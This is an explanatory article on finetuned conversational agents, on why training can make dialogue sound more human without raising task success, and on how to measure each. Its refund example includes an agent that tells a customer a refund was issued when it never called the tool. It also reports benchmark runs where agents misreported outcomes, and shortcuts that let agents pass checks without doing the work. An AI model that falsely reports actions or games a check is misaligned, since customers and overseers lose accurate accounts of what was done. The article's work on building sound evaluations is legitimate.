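# Style versus substance in finetuned agents: why dialogue can sound more natural while the agent achieves no more

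## What a finetuned agent is, and how naturalness differs from success

A finetuned agent is a language model that developers have trained further to pursue a goal over several turns, by sending messages or operating software. It might haggle over a price, play a bluffing game or settle a customer's complaint. Developers often start from recordings of people doing the job well, and the model usually picks up how those people talk. But an agent can come to sound much more like a person without closing more deals or resolving more complaints than it did before. This is a problem for the people who train such agents, and a bigger one for anyone who judges them by reading their conversations.

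### The refund agent

For example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods might use an agent to handle refund requests. Under the shop's rules, customers who ask within 30 days of delivery get their money back. After 30 days, the shop offers store credit, but customers who send a photo showing that the item is faulty can still get their money back for up to a year. Any request over €200 goes to a human employee.

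The agent is built on a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, the model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and training adjusts its parameters, the network's numerical weights, to reduce its prediction errors. Most of this training, called pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text. To write, the model adds one token to the text, then uses the longer text to predict the next.

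A language model only generates text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and feeds back the results. If the model in a refund agent writes `refund(order=4471, amount=40)`, the harness treats the line as a tool call and sends the money. If the same model writes "I've refunded your €40", the harness passes the sentence to the customer and no money moves. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer service agents, the agent must either send a message or make a tool call on each turn, and cannot do both.

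Decision tokens determine an agent's move, such as the amount in a refund, the price in an offer or a vote in a game. They are a small minority of the refund agent's output. Most of the rest is greeting, apology and explanation.

Under the definition in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the refund agent differs from a simple chatbot because its model controls the workflow. The model determines whether the next step is to look up the order, ask for a photo, pay the refund, or hand the case over. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because the right decision depends on context.

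An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In the notation of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the situation *s* at a given turn consists of the task instruction, everything the agent has done so far and everything the environment has returned. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next action *a* in that situation. This rule is stored in the model's parameters rather than written down. *τ²-Bench* instead uses "policy" to mean the company's rulebook, which the agent receives as text in its instructions. An agent may have this rulebook in its prompt and still follow a learned policy that disregards it.

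Strategy is the part of the policy that serves the goal by determining which move to make, when, and based on what information. For example, checking the delivery date before promising a refund is strategy. Opening with "Hi Dana, sorry to hear that" is also part of the policy, but it doesn't affect whether the refund is correct.

### Three kinds of training

Finetuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Van Duijn and colleagues say its uses include giving a customer service bot a consistent tone of voice and teaching a model to use tools, so in principle it can change what an agent does as well as how it sounds. Three kinds of finetuning are common.

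Supervised finetuning works from demonstrations: recorded dialogues or sequences of actions, by a person or a stronger model, that serve as training examples. Say the shop has kept 5,000 chats by Marta, its best clerk, along with a log of her tool calls. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts, token by token, what Marta wrote and did, and when the model is an agent researchers also call this behaviour cloning. (One gauge of progress is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The lower it is on Marta's chats, the more the model expects her words.)

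Training on preferences needs a judge, either a person or a language model, to score or compare dialogues. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two replies to the same customer, and training makes replies like it more likely. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised finetuning adjusts the model one token at a time, while preference training works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends one preference-training method for uses that include tone and style in chat messages.

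Outcome training rewards the agent for the result of the whole interaction, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, each result gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For the refund agent, a program could score each chat by comparing the shop's final records with what the rules require. Real customers would not put up with thousands of practice runs, so developers often have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the customer.

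Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that supervised finetuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program's check teaches judgment. This summary is easy to remember but a little too simple for agents, because Marta's chats contain her decisions as well as her phrasing, and a model that copies the chats copies both. It is harder to establish what the model learns from those decisions.

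### Two measures of one conversation

Naturalness is how much an agent's dialogue resembles what a person would say at that point in the conversation. Researchers who study text generation have usually asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text, a definition that *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) traces to several earlier papers. *NormGenesis* (2025) instructs judges rating naturalness to ignore whether a reply is factually correct. This is right, because a judge who marks a reply down for being false is no longer measuring naturalness.

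Task success is whether the agent reached the goal, judged by the outcome regardless of how the dialogue reads. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example: a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent's goal is to settle each request as the shop's rules require, so it succeeds if it correctly refuses a refund and fails if it gives a generous one to a customer who changed their mind on day 50.

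*clem:todd* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, measures both success and naturalness. A judge answers yes or no on whether the conversation fulfilled all of the user's intentions. The judge separately rates how humanlike each speaker is, from 1 (constant repetition, or speech that is hard to understand) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human).

Suppose Dana writes to the shop: "Hi, the kettle from order 4471 came twelve days ago and it leaks. Can I get my €40 back?" Twelve days is well within the limit, so she should get her money back. Four versions of the agent answer her.

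The first agent is both natural and successful. It looks up the order, issues the refund and writes: "Oh no, a leaky kettle is the last thing anyone needs in the morning. Your €40 is on its way back to your card and should be there by Thursday."

The second agent writes: "Ugh, sorry, I hope it didn't soak the whole counter! I've just put your refund through, so look out for the €40 by Thursday." It never called the refund tool. Dana thanks it and leaves, but the shop's records contain no refund. The agent sounded natural and failed, and the scoring rules of such tests have to cover this case. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives no credit to an agent that promises to pass a case to a manager but never enters the hand-off. An agent could also sound natural and fail by telling Dana, in warm, idiomatic English, that the shop only offers store credit on kettles,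 or by sending her €14 instead of €40.

The third version answers, "Request acknowledged. Order 4471: located. Refund, 40.00 EUR, original payment method: complete. Request acknowledged. Case closed." The reply is stilted and doesn't sound like Marta. But the agent succeeded at the task, because it called the tool with the right order and the right amount, and the money arrives on Thursday.

The fourth agent replies, "State order number." Dana gives it again, and the agent repeats, "State order number." After the third round she closes the chat window, and nothing appears in the records. The dialogue is stilted, and the agent fails at the task.

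If Dana had rated these chats right after they ended, she would probably have rated the second similarly to the first, but by Friday she would rate it similarly to the fourth.

Manner is part of the service, so an agent that issues the correct refund but speaks stiffly has arguably not done its whole job. Anthropic likewise treats the quality of the interaction as part of what is tested in conversational agents. In its example of a refund for a frustrated customer, a language model with a written rubric checks for empathy, and a separate check of the system's state looks for a processed refund. Caring about both is a good reason to score them separately, because in a single blended score a gain in warmth can hide a drop in completed refunds. Naturalness also differs from meeting the customer's needs, since a stiff reply can still give a plain explanation or answer each of a customer's three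 questions. Deng and colleagues score needs of this kind separately from task completion.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) lists the duties of a customer service agent: communicate with users, retrieve information, follow business rules, and carry out actions that change the service's records. As a customer, Dana observes the communication directly, but for the other three duties she mostly has to rely on what the agent tells her.

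### Copying Marta and having her strategy

Suppose nearly all of Marta's 5,000 customers write within 30 days of delivery. In each of those chats, she looks up the order, sees a recent date, apologises and gives a refund. The log records the look-up, the apology and the refund, but not her reason for the refund, which was that the date fell within the 30-day limit.

At least two policies fit this record. One is to look up the order, apologise and refund. The other is to look up the order, refund if delivery was at most 30 days ago, and otherwise find out whether the item is faulty. In the chats with recent deliveries, both policies produce the same actions and can produce the same wording.

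Then a customer writes on day 41 because he no longer likes the colour of his toaster. Marta would offer store credit, and so would an agent with her strategy, but an agent with the first policy looks up the order, apologises in Marta's voice and refunds him. Reading its earlier chats would not have exposed the difference, because both agents would have acted the same way until the date changed. The test of whether an agent has a strategy, or has only copied the moves that came from one, is what it does when the situation calls for a different move from the one in the examples. Game theorists similarly define a strategy as fixing a move for every position, including positions that never come up in play. In practice, an agent's moves should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the customer's spelling or mood does.

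The same gap appears in smaller decisions. Marta often asks for the order number in her first reply because most customers forget to include it. An agent that has learned to ask at that point, but not to check whether the customer has already given the number, will ask Dana too, even though it is in her message. The question may well use Marta's exact words and sounds natural on its own, but it is the wrong thing to ask Dana.

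Copying can still teach strategy. If Marta's chats included many late requests, a model would have to track the delivery date to predict her refunds well, and it might learn her rule or something close to it. A pretrained model may also have learned roughly how refund limits work before finetuning. But Marta's behavior is only a proxy for the goal. If she bent the rules for regular customers, an agent that followed them would resemble her less and succeed more often.

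### How much the claim covers

The claim is that training can raise an agent's average naturalness over many requests without raising its average success. Dana's four chats show only that neither quality guarantees the other in a single conversation.

Suppose the shop runs its agent on the same 200 requests before and after finetuning it on Marta's chats. Before finetuning, the agent settles 124 correctly, and judges rate its naturalness 2.9 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, the judges rate it 4.3, but it still settles 124. The claim is that this can happen. Both measures could also rise, as they would if the agent settled 160 after finetuning. The claim also doesn't imply that natural dialogue makes the agent less successful. A customer who finds the agent easy to talk to may mention, unprompted, the detail that decides the case.

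The claim also does not extend to all training after pretraining. Lambert rejects outright the view that such training is only a matter of style. His counterexample is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which can lead a model to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

The total of 124 could stay the same even if finetuning changed more than the agent's tone. The agent may have learned to settle 20 requests that it used to get wrong, for example by asking for a photo of the fault, and started to fail 20 others that it used to get right, for example by paying out on day 41. Checking for this would require comparing the shop's records request by request.

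## Measuring whether the agent achieved the goal

To compare the shop's records request by request, the developer has to know what they should contain after each one, and it is best to write this down before anyone reads a chat. For Dana's kettle, the right outcome is one refund of €40 on order 4471 and no other change. For the toaster on day 41, it is store credit and no refund. If the developer decides on the right outcome after reading the agent's friendly explanation, a €14 refund may seem like a reasonable compromise.

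The right measure of success depends on the task. In a sale, it is the value the agent obtained. If the agent sells an item at €85 for a seller who won't accept less than €60, it gains €25, and if there is no deal, it gains nothing. Counting closed deals instead would favour an agent that accepts every first offer. In a game, the measure is the share of wins against the same opponents before and after finetuning. In technical support, it is whether the fault is fixed, which can't be established from the customer thanking the agent and saying goodbye.

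### How τ-bench checks an outcome

The company Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, and it has become a standard test for customer service agents. Each task has a database of orders or flight reservations, a rulebook for the agent and instructions for a simulated customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected state. The agent scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for a fact the customer needed.

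*τ²-Bench* adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Its program runs assertion functions, which test the final state, such as whether the phone's service is connected. The designers built each task from functions that cause a fault, repair it and test for the repair. They can therefore check the task itself, because the test should fail until every repair has run and pass afterwards. *τ²-Bench* also allows criteria that depend on the transcript, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause, but the telecom tasks don't use them. Sierra's later release, *τ³-Bench* (2026), adds banking tasks, which it again scores by the changes to the database, not by how polished the conversation sounds.

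Most steps in a transcript have little effect on a score like this. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated actions that change the database, such as issuing a refund, from those that only look something up. Database-changing actions made up 14% to 18% of all steps. In the airline runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing database-changing action, compared with a reference solution, cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. This difference is partly true by definition, since look-ups don't change the database, but developers can still use it to decide which steps to inspect first.

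### Repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different outcomes. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). τ-bench reports this as pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all *k* attempts.

Whether a real agent does that badly depends on where its failures fall. An agent that always settles the same 160 of the shop's 200 requests, and always fails the other 40, also averages 80%. But it succeeds four times running on 80% of requests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

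*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeeded. The agent with 160 dependable requests scores 1, and the agent with an 80% chance on every request scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

An agent can score high on consistency by failing consistently, so the developer needs both the consistency score and the success rate. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *Benchmark*, a cleaned-up set of τ-bench airline tasks, one agent succeeds 32.1% of the time and scores 0.69 for outcome consistency, while another succeeds 65.4% of the time and scores 0.31.

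*E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, shows that a single attempt can mislead. Its best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three tries, but only 58.8% all three times. That is better than the 40% expected if every task were equally hard, so the failures cluster on certain tasks. But on about 29% of tasks the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a single run could have shown either result. A chat that a developer picks for a demonstration can mislead in the same way.

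### Success and satisfaction in one formula

Researchers tried to relate success to customers' opinions long before language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service for train times:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* · N(*cᵢ*)

The term κ (kappa) measures task success, or how often the details exchanged in the dialogue, such as the departure city, match the correct ones, adjusted for lucky guesses: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the actual share of matches and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Each *cᵢ* is a cost of the dialogue, such as the number of turns or of utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. N puts the measures on a common scale by expressing each as standard deviations from its average. The weights α and *wᵢ* come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction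 ratings from task success and costs.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented data on two train agents. Agent A checks details explicitly ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while Agent B includes its understanding of the route in its next question.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction (ratings from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
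| Performance by the fitted formula | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so the agent that gets more journeys right scores lower. With so few users, even the invented difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the example shows that "performance" is a prediction of user satisfaction, because the weights were fitted to satisfaction. Someone who wants to know whether the agent gets the trains right should look at κ by itself, which *PARADISE* does keep separate. Walker and colleagues also warn against applying the weights to other agents or tasks, and note that κ gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one.

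### Real customers and τ-bench's check

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared τ-bench's scores with the opinions of real people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave them the instructions that τ-bench gives its user simulator. The participants had 495 conversations with the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, three for each of 165 airline and retail tasks. Afterwards they answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it felt human-like and whether they would use it again. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 different user simulators.

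When people played the customer, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time by τ-bench's check. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were easier to deal with. OpenAI's GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote three words or fewer in 1% of turns, compared with 29%. When the task was to return an air purifier, the person gave details in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o took three. Four smaller models, which other researchers had finetuned to imitate users or behave in a human-like way, produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role, not to realism.

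Participants' judgments of success often differed from the check's scores. Participants reported success about as often in conversations that the check scored 0, a fail (70.6%), as in those it scored 1, a pass (67%). They judged the other 33% of the passes to be failures or only partial successes.

Part of the 33% is less of a conflict than it looks. The survey had a separate answer for cases where a policy prevented the agent from doing what the customer wanted and the agent explained this clearly. The check gave 81% of those conversations a score of 1, because the agent had done its job even though the customer didn't get the refund or flight change.

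Customers rated human-likeness, efficiency and overall quality nearly the same whether the check had scored the conversation 0 or 1, so their ratings would have been almost no help in guessing whether the database was right. But the study only compares one agent's better and worse conversations, so it doesn't show how finetuning that agent to sound more natural would affect its success rate.

Replacing the human raters with a model makes the ratings worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did. If a judge already rates a stiff agent as human-like, the scale has little room left to show an improvement.

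### Is the check wrong, or can customers not tell?

The disagreement about success may arise because τ-bench's check is faulty or because customers cannot tell whether the database is right.

The check has faults, and some of them fail an agent that did everything correctly. Cuadron and colleagues found a retail task whose answer key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, which the rulebook forbids. In other tasks the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file, so the agent has to guess which one is in the key. Princeton kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks after removing those with wrong keys, ambiguous instructions or impossible dates. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that about 10% of airline and retail tasks were invalid even in a version with earlier repairs.

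Faults like these matter more as agents improve. Yano and colleagues compared 47 airline tasks, of which 41 were sound and six were invalid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the sound tasks and 27.8% of the invalid ones, so about two-thirds of its failures were on invalid tasks.

Other faults in the benchmark let an agent pass without doing anything useful. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks involve an impossible request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the database alone, so an agent that never replies passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. A few tasks check the agent's messages for a piece of database text, and an agent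 can pass those by printing the entire database. Yano and colleagues found that the benchmark also treated empty replies as technical errors and left those runs out of the score. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, but 28.7% once empty replies counted as failures.

Faulty tasks seem unlikely to explain most of the 70.6% of zero-scoring conversations that people called successes. If 36.4% of all conversations scored 0, these disputed failures make up about a quarter of the total. The 24 airline tasks that Princeton removed, plus a tenth of the 115 retail tasks, come to about 21% of the 165 tasks. To explain most of the disputed failures, nearly all of these tasks would have to score 0 every time while still satisfying the customer, and some of the faults make the check too lenient, not too strict. Another likely cause is that real people depart from the script.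 If a participant accepts a different flight and the agent books it, the customer is satisfied but the database doesn't match the answer key.

So the other explanation is still quite possible. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw some traces of the agent's tool use, which is more than Dana sees, but no one can tell from a trace of a search whether the final database is correct.

The most direct evidence comes from agents that operate websites through a browser. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks. A language model played 44 users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, and phrased each request as that user would. After the agent finished, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and judged whether the task was done. For tasks that change something on a site, such as sending an email or booking a stay,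 it answered again after seeing what had actually changed.

The agent had failed in 800 such runs, according to the automatic check. The simulated users at first judged the task complete in 56% of these runs, but in 27% after seeing the state of the site. That was the only new information they received, so not having it accounts for about half of the apparent successes. The simulated users are language models, which tend to be generous raters, so real people might judge fewer of the runs complete at first.

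Some of the remaining 27% were probably right. One user asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending a job offer, and the agent stopped before sending it. The user rated the run 5 out of 5, but the check, which Li and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, required a sent offer and recorded a failure. The check measured the wrong goal in 11.2% of the runs that scored lower than the same task in its original wording, because the user had asked for the stop. In other runs the agent misreported what it had done, much as Dana's second agent did. With the requested stops excluded, simulated users judged 55% of the lower-scoring website actions to be done when the agent misreported the outcome, and 41% when it didn't.

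Users were also sometimes dissatisfied when the agent succeeded. When an agent fully completed a request that the user had phrased in their own words, the user gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time and a rating of 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. For requests in the benchmark's original wording, users gave the top rating 84.1% of the time. Some of the lower ratings reflect preferences that the check didn't cover.

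Both explanations are therefore partly right, so neither measure is enough on its own. A customer's opinion can't replace a check of the records, and that check is only as reliable as the answer key it uses.

### Choosing and auditing an outcome check

For the refund agent, the following rules would catch most of the faults above. Several come from the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

- Write down every acceptable final state for each request before running the agent. If the shop lets customers choose between a refund to their card and one to PayPal, a key that lists only the card will fail correct work.
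- Compare the whole database. An agent that refunds Dana and also cancels a stranger's order should fail.
- Run some agents that deserve to fail, such as one that never replies and one that refunds everybody. If nearly all the test requests come from the first 30 days, the agent that refunds everybody will score almost as well as Marta, and the test needs more late requests.
- Run a scripted correct solution for each request. The check should fail before it runs and pass afterwards.
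- Where the right answer is to refuse, require some sign of work as well as an unchanged database. The log should show that the agent looked up the delivery date, and the customer should have received the reason.
- Count empty replies and malformed tool calls as failures of the agent. Discard a run only if the user simulator or the server broke down.
- Run each request several times, and report how many requests the agent settles every time alongside the average.
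- Look into odd patterns. When good agents keep failing an easy request, the key may be wrong, and when weak agents pass a hard one there may be a shortcut.
- Ask customers separately whether they think the request is settled and whether they liked the service, then read the chats where their answer and the check disagree, with the records open. Give correct refusals their own label, or they will look like disputes.
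- If a user simulator plays the customers, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard requests with people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and see whether the agents still rank in the same order.
- If the audit turns up a mistake in the key, correct it and rescore the agent from before finetuning as well as the one from after.

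## Measuring naturalness, and what people notice when they judge it

Naturalness can't be checked against a single correct answer. When Dana reports a leaking kettle, only one change to the shop's records is right, but Marta could reply naturally in many ways. So developers either measure how well the agent's model predicts what people wrote, or show the agent's own replies to a judge. These methods can give opposite results for the same agent.

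### Perplexity on real replies

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. For a real reply of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w_N*, that followed a conversation *c*, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ* | *c*, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁) )

Suppose Marta wrote "Sorry about that", and each word is one token. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1/8, then "about" 1/4, then "that" 1/2. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would have the same perplexity. If finetuning raises all three probabilities to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. The lowest possible value is 1. The developer should measure perplexity on chats that the model has not trained on, since it may have memorised its training chats.

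The best-known evidence for this measure comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the average of the two scores. The question about specificity was needed because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave replies that made sense 70% of the time, more often than the chatbot DialoGPT did.

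But perplexity is measured on text that people wrote, so it can miss problems in what the agent writes. Meena's score rose from 72% to 79% when the researchers filtered its replies and changed how it picked tokens, neither of which alters the trained model's perplexity. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it a poor way to compare models from different developers.

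### Choosing the more human-like reply

Another approach is to show people two replies without saying where they came from, and ask which is more human-like. Çalık and Akkus (2025) did this in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* after finetuning three models. For the training data, a larger model answered each question once in a conversational style and once in a formal, impersonal one, and preference training pushed the three models towards the conversational answers. The "human-like" examples were therefore a language model's imitations of human conversation. In one example, the conversational answer recounts advice from a grandmother, while the formal one says that a language model has no personal experiences.

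Online voters then compared each finetuned model with its original on 500 questions, casting 2,000 votes in all. Çalık and Akkus also ran six standard benchmarks before and after finetuning.

| Model | Voters chose the finetuned version | Change in instruction following (IFEval), points | Average change on the other five benchmarks, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | −9.11 | −0.02 |
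| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | −3.01 | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.6% | −9.29 | +1.07 |

Scores on the other five benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, barely changed on average, while voters overwhelmingly preferred the new style. The reported averages over all six fell by 1.20, 0.20 and 0.65 points (the first should be about 1.5, going by the individual scores), mostly because of IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. The lower IFEval scores are worrying for an agent that has to follow a shop's rules, but IFEval's instructions are mostly about the form of an answer, so a chattier model could break more of them without getting worse at applying a 30-day limit. None of the six benchmarks tests an agent over a whole conversation with a customer.

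The votes may also measure naturalness less well than they seem to. The original models often opened with disclaimers like "I am just a language model", which anyone would recognize as a machine's. Most voters were high school students, generally not native English speakers. Since both replies came from machines, the votes can't measure how close either was to what a person would have written.

### One model, with and without a persona

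The three-party Turing test compares an AI system directly with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released their results in 2025. An interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen. One witness was another participant and the other was an AI system, and both tried to come across as human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

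Every language model received a prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

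| AI witness | Prolific | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |

The two GPT-4.5 rows are the most useful here because the parameters were identical, so the model knew the same facts and could reason equally well in both conditions. The only difference was a paragraph of instructions to adopt a persona, which changed the model's style and gave it a character to talk about. The persona raised its pass rate among Prolific participants by 33 percentage points. If the pass rate measured ability, this increase would mean that the instructions had made GPT-4.5 much more capable.

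When interrogators explained their judgments, they most often cited linguistic style (27% of reasons), such as a witness making a typo. The flow of the interaction was second (23%), for example when a witness kept avoiding questions. Interrogators cited knowledge and reasoning far less often, and asked about them in only 12% of games, while 61% of games included small talk.

Showing knowledge could even make a witness seem less human. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they reasoned that a witness must be human because the witness didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing what they knew. Such mistakes help in a guessing game, but a shop doesn't want an agent that is vague about the refund limit.

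Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, whereas a machine that people couldn't tell from a human would win half of its games. Jones and Bergen argue that this happens because the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Similar cues affect judgments of single texts. In *A moral Turing test*, a text's length, typos and use of "I" influenced whether participants thought a person had written it.

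Longer conversations don't seem to change the results much. With 15 minutes per game, interrogators picked GPT-5 with the same persona as the human 59.3% of the time, and ELIZA 16.8%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish.

### What software picks up

Software can easily find some differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The original interrogators had identified the human 68.5% of the time when the model had no persona and 39.9% when it had one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse with the persona, falling from 95.8% to 59.0%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each token is to a language model, was about equally accurate in both conditions and got 89.4% right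 overall.

GPTZero still isn't a good measure of naturalness. When the machine was ELIZA, whose replies are obviously mechanical, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Claude was right every time. GPTZero detects the statistical patterns of modern language models, which a stilted agent can lack. The third refund agent might therefore pass as human, even with its "Request acknowledged".

Making a reply harder to detect as AI-written can also change what it says. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write replies in the style of real social media users. Even after the researchers had tuned the models and prompts, a trained classifier could tell the replies from human ones with 70% to 80% accuracy, and finetuning sometimes made them easier to detect. When they generated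 20 candidates and kept the one hardest to detect, it matched the meaning of the user's real reply less well. A different meaning isn't necessarily worse on social media, but it could be when an agent is replying about a refund.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model as the judge. *MirrorBench* (2026), which tests simulated users, has a model compare a dialogue with a human reference, pick the more human-like of two dialogues, or score one against a rubric. It can also have the judge compare a human conversation with itself. This control is worth copying because if a judge gives Marta's real chats only 4.4 out of 5, an agent that scores 4.3 is already close to her level.

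Such judges are much more reliable on some tasks than on others, even apart from the inflated human-likeness scores that Zhou and colleagues found. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, the judge's naturalness scores agreed well with people's (κ = 0.70). Whenever people rated two systems significantly differently, the judge ranked them in the same order. But for the therapy dialogues in *StoryMI* (2026), model judges gave every system high marks for naturalness, while human experts gave one system 3.2 out of 5. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, nine AI judges were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. A developer can check how reliable a judge is for a particular agent by having people rate a few dozen of the agent's dialogues.

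### HAL: turning cues into a reward

Once there is a score for naturalness, developers can train on it. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built theirs from the same 557 pairs of Turing test transcripts. The interrogators' own explanations were too inconsistent and too often wrong, so the researchers had GPT-5 guess which witness was human and give its reasons. It produced 2,735 of them, which came down to 32 traits after the researchers grouped similar ones and had a language model remove the duplicates. GPT-5 then rated each witness from 1 to 5 on every trait, and a logistic regression found the weights that best separated humans from machines. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights hardly reduced its accuracy, which was 77%. The score is

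*H* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* + *b*

where *aᵢ* is the rating on trait *i*, *wᵢ* is the trait's weight and *b* is a constant.

Brief, casual replies have by far the largest weight, at 1.37. Small typos and uneven punctuation have a weight of 0.71, and lowercase texting has 0.47. Strangely, "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has −0.73, so a witness whose rating for phrasing rises from 2 to 4 loses about 1.5 points. Asking natural follow-up questions also lowers the score. This is probably because each weight reflects what a trait adds once the others are known, and because the AI witnesses were also good at idiom. The score measures how these people differed from these machines in a guessing game, and some of those differences won't apply when an agent handles refunds.

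The researchers generated 12,600 dialogues in which a made-up patient visits a doctor, seven for each patient. They scored the dialogues and paired higher-scoring with lower-scoring ones for the same patient, which gave 7,175 pairs for preference training. Then 69 people played the doctor and chatted with two AI patients at a time. The finetuned Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the original model won 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%. The gain over the original was modest, and each model had just over 200 comparisons.

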